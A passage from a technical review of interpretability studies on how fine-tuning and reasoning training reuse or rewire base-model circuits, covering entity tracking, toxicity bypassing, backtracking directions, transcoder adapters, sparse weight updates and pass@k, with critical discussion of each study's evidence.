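| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The base model's 72-head circuit recovers 97 per cent of Vicuna's accuracy, 89 per cent of Goat's and 88 per cent of FLoat's. Random sets of 72 heads score about zero, so this is strong evidence that the circuit persists. However, the circuit accounts for less than half of the improvement from arithmetic training. In Goat, it scores 0.07 higher than in the base model, while the full model's accuracy rose by 0.16.

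Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning added components to the circuit. Judging by the last column of the table, most of these components seem to have been useful already before fine-tuning. The 175 heads in Goat's circuit score 0.77 in Llama-7B with its original weights, which is better than both the 72-head circuit and the whole base model. The team suspects that some heads outside the circuit work against the right answer. If so, part of the gain from fine-tuning may come from weakening those heads.

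The two circuits also differ in size partly because of the researchers' choices. Path patching ranks heads but doesn't set a cutoff, and the team started with 90 heads for Llama and 200 for Goat before removing the unhelpful ones. Of the 72 places in Llama's circuit, 54 also appear in the same group in Goat's, so the larger circuit contains most of the smaller one.

### Patching between models

To find which step had improved, the team ran the same prompt through Goat and Llama, and patched the output of chosen heads in Goat into the same heads in Llama. They repeated this method, which they call cross-model activation patching, with FLoat.

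Replacing the output of Llama's value fetchers with output from the fine-tuned models raised Llama's accuracy to theirs, and doing the same for the position transmitters also raised it substantially. The researchers conclude that the fine-tuned models pass on better information about position and form a better representation of the right object. The method works only if Llama can use the fine-tuned models' activations, so the result is also evidence that the models share axes.

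The result for the value fetchers is weak evidence of where the improvement began, because these heads come last in the circuit and their output reflects any improvement in the earlier steps. The result for the position transmitters is more informative, because it depends on Llama's own value fetchers using the new information, which they do successfully. But the team patched the heads of the larger Goat and FLoat circuits, so even this gain may come partly from heads outside the original 72.

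### Wrappers over existing abilities

Two earlier studies also suggest that fine-tuning leaves existing computations in place, though both used small models. Jain, Kirk and colleagues controlled what each model learned first in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023). In one experiment, they trained a transformer to count letters in strings, almost always the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter b, using strings that each had exactly one more b than a. The model could therefore get the right answer by counting a's as before and adding one.

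Fine-tuning seems to have added a small part to the model, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper, and left its ability to count a's largely intact. When fine-tuning used a learning rate (the size of each training step) one hundredth of the original, removing 5 to 15 neurons made the model count a's again. A simple probe could still read the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's activations.

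The team also retrained the model on its old task, counting a's, and it recovered within 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had first learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn the same task. Recovery took only 100 to 1,000 steps if the original training had included plenty of b-counting.

One experiment used models that write simple children's stories. After fine-tuning to avoid plot twists, one model included twists in 12 per cent of its stories, the same rate as a model that had never seen any. Both models then trained on stories with twists. After 30 steps, the first used twists in 56 per cent of its stories and the second in 31 per cent. The first model's faster learning shows that it had kept something useful, but it doesn't show that the model was still using its old circuit before the retraining.

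Wrappers also don't always form. In a transformer whose weights the team had set by hand to count a's, attention stayed on the a's after most fine-tuning runs, so the old computation survived. Attention changed only when the learning rate was higher and the data no longer allowed the model to use the number of a's as a shortcut.

### Bypassed toxic components

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimisation to make GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, produce less toxic text. The model's average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

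The researchers treated each MLP as a collection of neurons. Leaving out constant offsets, its output is

MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here kᵢ determines which activations x make neuron i active, σ is the nonlinear function, and vᵢ is the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. The team identified 128 neurons whose vᵢ most resembled a direction for toxicity, and many of these vectors made insults or obscenities more likely. Subtracting one of them from the last layer reduced the toxicity score to 0.305.

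Preference training barely changed these neurons. Every set of weights, including the toxic neurons' kᵢ and vᵢ, had a cosine above 0.99 with its original value. But the toxic neurons became less active on the same prompts, because many small changes across the layers had shifted the residual stream and lowered x · kᵢ. For example, if the shift lowers x · kᵢ from 2 to −1, the neuron's contribution after GPT-2's nonlinear function drops from about 2vᵢ to about −0.2vᵢ.

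Lee and colleagues therefore say that training bypassed the toxic components. In support, they reactivated the toxic vectors, and the model became toxic again. Whether the circuit survived depends on how we define it, because the components that produce toxic text are still there but the rest of the model activates them less strongly.

### Evidence for rewiring

Researchers can distinguish changes in a circuit's components from changes in their connections by describing the circuit as a graph, with components as nodes and connections as edges. Suppose that head A feeds head C and head B feeds head D in the base model, but after fine-tuning, A feeds D and B feeds C. All four nodes remain but both original edges are gone, so a study that lists only heads would find no change.

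Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that earlier studies found little change in circuits because they used tasks the base model could already do, or fine-tuned on general data. They therefore chose mathematical tasks that the open model Pythia-1.4B does badly and trained it on each one.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after updating all weights |
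|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3% | 79.2% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 95.8% |
| Continuing number sequences | 15.7% | 91.5% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 91.4% |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32.0% | 100% |

Testing every edge separately would take too long, so the team estimated each edge's importance from gradients. They took a prompt and an altered version of it, such as one with a plus sign changed to a minus, and calculated

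score = |(e_altered − e_original) · average gradient of the loss|

where e is the activation passed along the edge, and the average covers five steps between the two prompts. The 5 per cent of edges with the highest scores formed the circuit. The team repeated this at ten checkpoints during fine-tuning, which for the main results used an adapter.

Most nodes stayed in the circuit, but edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. The changed edges were mainly in the middle layers, new nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, and the earliest layers changed little. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with two other kinds of adapter, when they updated all the weights, and in two larger models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. The largest model changed most, but the three models come from different families, so size may not be the reason.

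There are a few reasons to be cautious about the comparison between nodes and edges:

- A node stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its edges does. We would therefore expect nodes to change less than edges even if the edges changed at random.
- The cut-off is sharp. An edge can leave the circuit because its score drops slightly below another edge's, even if it does almost the same work as before.
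- The rate of change adds up the differences between successive checkpoints. An edge that leaves and then returns counts as two changes, although it is in the circuit both before and after training.

The rewiring does seem to matter, because the researchers could use it to improve training. When they gave larger adapters to the five layers whose edges had changed most, accuracy across the five tasks was on average 4 percentage points higher than when they gave them to five random layers, though about half of this advantage came from number sequences. This is good evidence that the measured changes identify layers where learning takes place, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning replaced one method of calculation with another.

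The change in edges is also difficult to interpret because the base model gives mostly wrong answers on these tasks. The circuits the team found before fine-tuning reproduce the base model's output well, scoring above 80 per cent on most tasks. But if a model gets only 18 per cent of sums right, a circuit that reproduces its output mostly produces wrong answers. The edges may therefore have changed because the model learned a calculation it couldn't do before, in which case there was no working circuit to preserve.

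### New attention heads after reasoning training

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) reports that reasoning training makes new attention heads important. A head counts as "new" if it is in the trained model's circuit but not in the earlier model's, since none of the fine-tuning methods in the study adds heads to the network. The main baselines were instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math models, so most of the results don't compare reasoning models directly with a base model.

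In DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, about two-thirds of the baseline's heads and all of its MLPs remained in the circuit, and many new heads joined. In separate training runs on the 1.5-billion-parameter baseline, supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions added many heads, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most stayed until the end. With reinforcement learning, heads joined and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell, and the final set of new heads was small. In a small Llama model, however, reinforcement learning activated many more heads, so the contrast between the two methods may depend on the starting model.

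To test whether the new heads matter, Park and colleagues set the output of about five to ten heads to zero in each distilled model. They compared the new heads with heads found only in the baseline's circuit and heads from a circuit for trivia questions. They tested the models on two years of the AIME mathematics competition, the easier AMC competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

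| Model and heads disabled | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B, new heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B, baseline-only heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B, trivia heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B, none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B, new heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B, baseline-only heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
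| 7B, trivia heads | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

These results are weak evidence that the new heads are responsible for better reasoning. In the smaller model, disabling them lowered every score, but disabling the baseline-only heads lowered GPQA and AMC scores more. In the larger model, disabling the new heads raised three of the four scores. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so the drop from 30.0 to 26.6 amounts to one problem.

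Disabling about ten of the heads that appeared during supervised fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Scores on every benchmark fell sharply, often close to zero. But disabling the trivia heads had the same effect in the smaller distilled model, so a collapse may only mean that the network can't work without those heads. In a trial with a gentler method, which replaced the heads' outputs with averages, disabling either the new heads or the baseline heads lowered the AMC score from about 60 to about 50.

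Some of the new heads already affected the model's answers before the training that supposedly produced them. The team took the heads that had joined the circuit after 100 steps of reinforcement learning and halved their activations in the original baseline. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 13.3 to 3.3, while its scores on two easier tests rose. Training therefore made heads that were already in use more important. Similarly, Goat's larger circuit already worked in Llama-7B.

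The choice of prompts may explain some of the difference between the circuits. The researchers built the reasoning model's circuit from its typical answer openings, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", and the baseline's from its more formal ones. A head could therefore appear in only one circuit because it responds to that model's writing style.

Another experiment in the paper used Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without visible reasoning, depending on markers in the prompt. Many more heads were active with reasoning turned off, though the weights were the same, so the prompt alone can have a large effect. Running the baseline and the reasoning model on identical text would help separate the effects of training from those of the prompt.

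### Whether the task or the measure decides

The studies differ in how well the earlier model could do the task, and in what the researchers compared.

| Study | Ability before training | What stayed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | Good (66%) | Heads and their roles | Accuracy of the heads' information, number of heads |
| Jain and colleagues, counting | Good at a related task | The old computation, in most conditions | A few neurons that alter its result |
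| Lee and colleagues | Already produced toxic text | Toxic neurons | How strongly they are active |
| Wang and colleagues | Poor (10–47%) | Most components | Many connections |
| Park and colleagues | Poor on hard problems (13% on AIME 2024) | About two-thirds of heads | Additional heads |

The results in the table are consistent with the idea that circuits persist mainly where the base model could already do the task. This is plausible because a computation that already works needs little change during training. But the comparison doesn't prove it, because the studies also differed in what they trained on. Prakash and colleagues tested a task that their models improved on without being trained on it directly, while Wang and colleagues trained on the task they tested. Direct training might change a circuit more, even if the base model could already do the task.

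The choice of measure probably explains at least as much of the disagreement. If we count only components, most persist even in the tasks that Pythia did badly. If we count connections, preference training against toxicity looks like a change to the circuit, although the base model could already do what the training suppressed. The entity-tracking study compared which heads belong to each circuit and what they do, but didn't measure how many connections changed, so some could have changed unnoticed.

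Applying the same measure to tasks of varying difficulty could separate the two explanations. Before fine-tuning, Pythia's accuracy at addition and subtraction falls from 46.9 per cent for numbers up to 100 to 9.9 per cent for numbers up to 500. If the model's initial ability determines how much its circuit changes, fewer connections should change in the easier task. The existing runs can't test this fairly, because the model trained on the easiest version for two passes through the data and on the others for four. A fair comparison would also need a baseline for how much the measured circuit varies between equally trained copies of the same model.

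For now, it seems likely that fine-tuning usually reuses the base model's components, but less likely that it preserves the strength of the connections between them, especially when it teaches a new skill. None of these studies used a model with more than 8 billion parameters, so the results could be different for the much larger models that companies deploy.

Two models fine-tuned from the same base can both keep most of a circuit and still fail on different inputs. Vicuna and Goat both keep most of Llama's entity-tracking circuit, but Vicuna gets 33 per cent of the box problems wrong and Goat only 18 per cent. If both were tested on the same problems, Goat must have solved at least 15 of every 33 that Vicuna got wrong.

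## What training for reasoning adds to a base model

Reasoning training is the hardest test of the claim that fine-tuning mostly strengthens or redirects what a base model already has. Reasoning models score far higher than their base models on difficult mathematics. Training could produce this improvement in three ways:

- Strengthening a mechanism: the base model already uses it in the right places, and training makes it more accurate.
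- Changing when the model uses a mechanism: the base model can do the step well but rarely does it at the right moment.
- Building a new mechanism: the base model doesn't perform the computation on any input.

The changes needed to train a model to check its sums depend on what the base model already does. If it checks its sums but often gets the check wrong, training only has to strengthen the check. If it checks only when a prompt asks it to, training has to change when it checks. If no prompt or steering makes it check, training has to build the ability. These changes can also combine, since a new circuit may take old features as its input.

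### The backtracking direction

Reasoning models often backtrack, which means that they drop a line of argument or a proposed answer and try another, typically after writing "Wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of this behaviour in DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They had another language model, GPT-4o, mark the places where the distilled model backtracked in 300 of its solutions. They then ran both models on these solutions and calculated a direction for each model:

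v = average activation shortly before backtracking − average activation overall

The activations came from layer 10 of 32, about 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracked, usually at the start of the previous sentence. Directions computed there worked better than directions computed at the moment of backtracking. The base model's direction and the distilled model's had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, so they probably represent much the same thing.

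Adding either direction to the distilled model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but neither direction had this effect in the base model. The feature therefore keeps its direction after distillation but has a different effect on behaviour, and distillation seems to have built a new circuit that uses it.

Multiplying the base model's backtracking direction by the output weights showed no significant direct push towards "wait" or "but", so later layers must help turn the direction into backtracking. Random noise also made the distilled model write "Wait" more often, but the backtracking direction had a much larger effect.

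It is unclear what the direction represents. It is active in much of the text, often where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. They present their result as an existence proof from a single pair of models.

Two further limitations call for caution. The base model's activations were recorded while it read the distilled model's solutions, so it may rarely activate this direction in text it writes itself. The main measure also counted only "wait" and "hmm", so it would have missed cases where the base model reconsidered its answer using different words.

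### A base model steered by its reasoning descendant

The experiment in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* tests a broader claim, that a base model can reason well if something else picks the right moment for each kind of step. The researchers built a hybrid in which the base model writes the solution and a reasoning model decides when to steer it. They published a first version in October 2025 and changed the method considerably for the ICML 2026 conference. The later method works as follows:

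1. To build a taxonomy of reasoning steps, the researchers train a very small SAE on the reasoning model's average activation for each sentence, with 10 or 15 latents for some models and at most three active per sentence. Each latent becomes a category, which another language model names from example sentences. The categories for one small model include algebraic manipulation, answer declarations and legal conclusions.
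2. To find a vector for each category, they have the base model read the reasoning model's solutions and predict every next token. They train only on positions where its prediction is wrong. At these positions, the activation h becomes h + α(h, c)·V_c, where V_c is the vector for category c and α is a strength set by a small neural network. Training adjusts both to make the reasoning model's next token more likely.
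3. To decide when to steer, the reasoning model reads the text that the base model has written so far. The SAE then serves as a classifier, and its most active latent gives the category. Steering affects about 5 to 29 per cent of tokens on average, depending on the models and the test.
4. To score the hybrid, the researchers calculate the share of the accuracy gap that it recovers.

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

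If the base model scores 40 per cent, the hybrid 55 and the reasoning model 60, the hybrid recovers 15 of the 20 percentage points, or 75 per cent of the gap.

One test problem asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for all x from 0 to 1. The base model alone got it wrong. The hybrid first found a value of 1, rejected it as too low, then tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, which gives the correct answer of 17. Steering can therefore lead a base model to check and revise its work, at least sometimes.

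The later version covers nine pairs of models. The hybrid recovers about 76 per cent of the gap on average for four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, trained from Qwen2.5 base models with reinforcement learning. The average for distilled models is about 11 per cent, but this appears to include Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which had both supervised training and reinforcement learning. The four DeepSeek models trained by distillation alone average about 8.5 per cent, which would put QwQ-32B at roughly 20 per cent.

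The first version reported a much broader result. Its hybrid recovered 91 per cent of the gap for QwQ-32B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 57 to 58 per cent for the two largest distilled models. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, and suggested that distillation may work the same way. The later figures support only the claim about reinforcement learning.

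### How much the hybrid owes to its helper

The first version includes tests that separate the effect of timing from the effect of steering in general. Besides the category vectors, that hybrid used one general vector, trained on random samples of the reasoning model's writing. These are the results for QwQ-32B on MATH500:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% | 0% |
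| General vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| General vector and random directions | 77.2% | 60% |
| General vector and randomly chosen categories | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4% | 100% |

Choosing the right category at the right time improved accuracy by 6.6 points over choosing at random, or 29 per cent of the gap. The general vector alone recovered twice as much. So even in the first version's best case, most of the gain came from pushing the base model towards the reasoning model's way of writing, rather than from taking each kind of step at the right time.

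A more basic objection is that the hybrid relies on a reasoning model that may already have computed the answer. The researchers reply that 15 vectors cannot carry enough information to produce the right text for hundreds of problems. But the sequence of choices among them can carry a lot of information. Each choice conveys up to log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits. If steering affects 120 tokens of a 1,000-token solution, the choices could convey about 470 bits, whereas specifying a whole number from 0 to 999 takes only 10.

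Nobody trained the reasoning model to send answers in this way, so it probably doesn't use most of this capacity. However, the first version also let it influence the output more directly. At each steered position, the hybrid tried several steering strengths and kept the token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability.

In the later version, the small network sets the strength from the base model's own activation, so the reasoning model's choice of tokens can help less. Average recovery on MATH500 for the four distilled models fell from 34 per cent in the first version to 8.5 per cent in the later one. Some of the earlier success may have come from that choice of tokens, although the prompts and the training data also changed between versions.

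The best evidence against the objection is that the hybrid's results differ between the two kinds of training. The hybrid uses the reasoning model's decisions in every pair, so if those decisions were enough, it should have worked for distilled models too. A more direct test would replace them with the decisions of a classifier that takes only the base model's activations as input.

Two other choices may inflate the 76 per cent figure. The method leaves the base model's weights unchanged but trains new ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions, the first layer of the strength-setting network alone has 3,584 × 512, or about 1.8 million, weights. The steering may therefore add abilities as well as bring out those the base model already has. The reasoning models also receive an instruction to work step by step, while the base models receive only the question. Giving the base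 models the same instruction might close part of the gap.

### Why distilled models may differ

Both studies include Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, and their results are compatible. Ward and colleagues found that the base model has a direction related to backtracking but lacks the later computation that acts on it. Adding the direction can't supply that computation, so steering should recover little of what distillation added. In the first version of the hybrid study, steering raised the base model's MATH500 score only from 27.8 to 29.6 per cent, while the distilled model scored 79.8 per cent. This is weak evidence about backtracking, because in the later version the categories the hybrid used most for this pair were restating the question and doing arithmetic.

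A plausible explanation for the difference is the source of the training text. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own solutions, so it can only reinforce behaviour that the model already shows at least occasionally. Distillation uses a teacher's text, which can include methods and habits that the base model would almost never produce, so it may have to add more to the model.

The comparison may also disadvantage distilled models. The researchers trained the category vectors on solutions of at most 2,048 tokens, but distilled models often write longer ones. One with 7 billion parameters averages around 4,000 tokens on MATH500. The vectors may therefore miss checks and changes of approach that come late in a solution.

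### Transcoder adapters

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, examined what distillation added by modelling the change in computation directly. Crosscoders compare the two models' activations, whereas this method approximates the difference between what their MLPs do. The team studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They took the distilled model, replaced each of its MLPs with the base model's, and added a small network T, the adapter, to make up the difference:

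MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_distilled(x)

T(x) = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b) + c

An adapter has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts a change in an MLP's output instead of reconstructing an activation. Its training penalises differences from the distilled model's predictions and from that model's residual stream at each layer. It also penalises the total activity of the adapter's features. During training, the researchers also ran activations from one model through the remaining layers of the other. This forced each adapter to reproduce the work of its own layer rather than leave mistakes for later adapters to correct.

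The 28 layers have 8,192 features each, about 229,000 in total. The team trained five sets of adapters, averaging 0.1 to 10 active features per layer on each token. These recovered 50 to 90 per cent of the distilled model's gain in accuracy on most tests and produced solutions of about the same length.

As a control, the team ran the model with the distilled attention layers and the base model's MLPs, but no adapters. It scored slightly higher than the base model on some mathematics tests but otherwise showed little sign of reasoning. The new attention heads that Park and colleagues found in distilled models therefore can't produce reasoning without changes to the MLPs. The adapters may still depend on changes in attention, because they always run with the distilled model's attention layers.

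Hu and colleagues had a language model sort 7,000 features by the text that activates them. About 48 per cent looked like ordinary language features, 37 per cent responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code, and only 8.6 per cent related to reasoning behaviour. They suggest that distillation may have taught the model more about these subjects than about how to reason. This would help explain why the hybrid does badly with distilled models, since a dozen or so steering vectors can hardly supply missing knowledge.

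The percentages are only a rough guide. The text that activated the features was technical reasoning, which would make technical features common whatever training had changed. As with crosscoder latents, the reasoning features may still be important even if there are few of them. A feature's examples also show where new computation takes place, but not whether the base model already represented the same thing.

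### What makes the model say "Wait"

The team then traced why the model wrote "Wait" after correctly finding the bases 21 and 49 in a competition problem and adding them to get 70. The main cause was a group of adapter features that make such words more likely. Their input came partly from features active at the prompt's formatting markers, and most of the rest came from the base model's processing of the text. This agrees with Ward and colleagues' conclusion that distillation reuses existing representations, although the tracing doesn't identify the particular direction they studied.

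The researchers found no features that checked the answer or represented doubt about it, and the number 70 contributed little. In this case, "Wait" seems to have been more of a learned habit than a response to a detected error. The word can still be useful, since any new attempt can reveal a mistake, but it isn't good evidence that the model suspected one.

The test of this account used 4,812 features that promote hesitation words and 811 that respond to formatting markers, together about 2.4 per cent of the adapter features.

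| Features in the model | Hesitations per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| All adapter features | 5.5 |
| All except the hesitation-word features | 1.5 |
| All except both groups | 0.5 |
| Formatting-marker features only | 0.2 |
| Hesitation-word features only | 1.5 |
| Both groups only | 8.2 |

Removing both groups cut the average solution from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. Accuracy did not fall on three of four tests, but on the hardest, AIME 2025, it fell from 26 to 20 per cent. Adding or removing 50,000 random features had smaller effects on hesitation. Suppressing the same computation in the distilled model itself also shortened its solutions and slightly reduced its accuracy.

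This is strong evidence that a small new mechanism produces most of the visible hesitation. But the mechanism adds little to accuracy on these tests, so hesitation, the most recognisable behaviour of a reasoning model, may be a poor guide to why it solves problems better.

### How few weights change

If reinforcement learning mostly reuses existing mechanisms, it might need to change only a few weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of published models before and after training, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. After reinforcement learning or preference training, 68.5 to 96 per cent of weights were unchanged, compared with 6 to 15 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86 per cent were unchanged even after more than 8,000 training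 steps.

The researchers then repeated two training runs while freezing all the weights that hadn't changed the first time. The new models performed at least as well as those from the first runs, and 90.5 and 94.0 per cent of their weights matched those of the earlier models. Freezing the weights therefore made little difference to these runs. Few weights had changed, but they were spread across nearly every layer, and as a group they could affect almost every direction on which each weight matrix acts.

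Zhu, Zhang and colleagues later argued in *The Path Not Taken* (2025) that the apparent sparsity comes partly from rounding. Developers usually store these models' weights in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of 0.00005 disappears when the weight is stored. Using a fixed limit of 0.00001 to decide whether a weight has changed also causes errors, because a weight that doubles from 0.000005 to 0.00001 counts as unchanged. With a limit that scales with each weight, Zhu and colleagues found that 36 to 92 per cent of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek's smallest distilled Qwen model kept only 2.8 per cent of its base model's stored weights.

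When the team raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared, so reinforcement learning does change many of the remaining weights, but by too little to show up after rounding. The contrast with supervised fine-tuning holds in both studies, and it fits the finding that distillation adds more to the base model than reinforcement learning does.

Zhu and colleagues also compared five models that started from the same distilled Qwen model and went through reinforcement learning on different data. In one layer, of the weights that changed in either of two models, 55 to 60 per cent changed in both. Random changes would have produced an overlap of 37 to 47 per cent. The overlap disappeared when the team rotated the network's axes without changing its outputs, so it depends on how the weights are arranged in the starting model. Models with the same starting point may therefore learn partly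 through the same weights, though training could increase a weight in one model and decrease it in another.

The number of changed weights is a poor measure of how much the computation changed, as McCann's edit to the bracket model showed. It is more informative to limit how much training can change the model and see what it still learns.

### Learning to reason with a handful of numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took this approach to an extreme. Their adapter changes each weight matrix W as follows:

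W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vₙPₙ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the strongest few components of W, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vₙ, which many or all layers can share. With 13 such numbers, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76 to 91 per cent. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached 83 per cent.

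At 16 bits each, 13 numbers hold 208 bits, about as much as 26 letters of plain text. That leaves little room for new mathematical methods, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. Morris and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to its simpler signal. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per solution, whereas supervised training teaches the model to reproduce every word, including many that don't matter to the answer.

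Part of the gain may only reflect a better fit to the test's format. In the paper's second experiment, which uses another set-up, the same untrained model scores 88.2 per cent on GSM8K instead of 76, and 13 trained numbers raise this only to 91.8. The averages over six tests, most of them harder, are more informative:

| Numbers trained | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Share of full gain | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Share of full gain |
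|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | 0% | 37.2 | 0% |
| 13 | 50.1 | 66% | not reported | not reported |
| 196 | 53.2 | 87% | 43.7 | 29% |
| 392 | 54.4 | 95% | 52.8 | 70% |
| All weights | 55.2 | 100% | 59.5 | 100% |

The first model had already been instruction-tuned, so its results concern a late stage of fine-tuning. The mathematics model needed more trainable parameters to achieve the same share of its gain. The Qwen models learned with fewer parameters than Llama did, perhaps because their pretraining included similar problems. The result may therefore depend on how much preparation happened before reinforcement learning.

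Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues extended the work to ten models from four families, including base models, in *How Low Can You Go* (2026). They replaced reinforcement learning with a search that tries a setting of the adapter, counts the problems the model then solves, and uses the counts so far to choose the next setting. When the adapter had at most four adjustable numbers, the search did at least as well as reinforcement learning. In one comparison of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the search needed about 2,000 solutions on average to pass the accuracy that reinforcement learning reached after 101,000.

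The search uses no worked solutions and does not calculate how to change any weight. Its success suggests that these improvements lie close to the starting model and are easy to find. However, the study mainly compares the two training methods, which can perform equally well even when neither improves the model much.

These results are in some tension with those of Zhu and colleagues, who found that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly avoids the strongest components of each weight matrix. The 13-number adapter acts only on those components, yet it works. Perhaps many different small changes can bring out the same abilities.

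### Whether training extends what a model can solve

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model couldn't solve in many attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves a problem 2 per cent of the time and the reasoning model trained from it solves the same problem 50 per cent of the time. The reasoning model is far better with one attempt, but with 200 attempts the base model has about a 98 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once. The base model can even overtake it if the reasoning model solves one problem 90 per cent of the time but never solves another, while the base model solves each 2 per cent of the time. With one attempt at each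 problem, the reasoning model averages 45 per cent and the base model 2 per cent, but with 200 attempts the reasoning model averages 50 per cent and the base model about 98 per cent.

Yue and colleagues (2025) reported this kind of reversal in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions its base model could already find, while distillation can help it find new ones. The results from the hybrid are consistent with this conclusion.

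One reply is that a correct final answer doesn't always come from correct reasoning. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would have about a 63 per cent chance of including the right one. Another reply is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some problems that the starting model failed on every attempt. But the starting model was one of DeepSeek's distilled models, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning can add to a pretrained base model.

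Pass@k can't show which of the three outcomes occurred. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts (0.5²⁰), so it seems unable to solve the problem. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95 per cent, the model will solve the problem about 36 per cent of the time. Strengthening existing mechanisms can therefore extend what a model solves in practice without creating new ones.

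### Larger models and longer training

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. The backtracking study used a model with 8 billion parameters, the transcoder adapter study used one with 7 billion, and the largest hybrid had 32 billion. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is much larger, but the evidence about it concerns only how many of its weights changed.

Frontier models may also get far more reinforcement learning than Olmo 3 Think, whose fine-tuning took only about nine days. Zhu and colleagues cite xAI when they note that developers now devote a large amount of computing to reinforcement learning, and xAI said in 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 this way at the scale of pretraining. Developers rarely publish the exact share of computing they use for reinforcement learning, so it is hard to say how typical Grok 4 is.

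More training gives a model more opportunity to build new mechanisms. Zhu and colleagues compared five sibling models and found that the two versions of Nvidia's long-trained model kept 36 and 38 per cent of their starting weights, while the other three kept 46 to 54 per cent. Greater size may have the opposite effect, since Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach most of their best performance. Repeating the hybrid experiment at several points in a long training run could show which effect is stronger. If the hybrid recovered less of the gap as training went on, that would suggest the model was increasingly learning things its base model couldn't do.

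## Knowledge, truth, refusal and persona before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning seems to preserve some kinds of content much better than others. A chat model gets most of its facts from its base model, but base models rarely refuse requests, so developers have to train refusal afterwards. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared factual knowledge, truth, refusal and confidence before and after fine-tuning, mainly in the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families.

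For Llama, the paper compares the base model with Meta's own chat model and with a version that other researchers fine-tuned on Tulu 3, an open collection of prompts and answers. Meta did not build its chat model from the Tulu version, although the paper describes that version as an intermediate stage. The two were fine-tuned separately from the same base model, so some of the results are also direct evidence about sibling models.

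### Where models store facts

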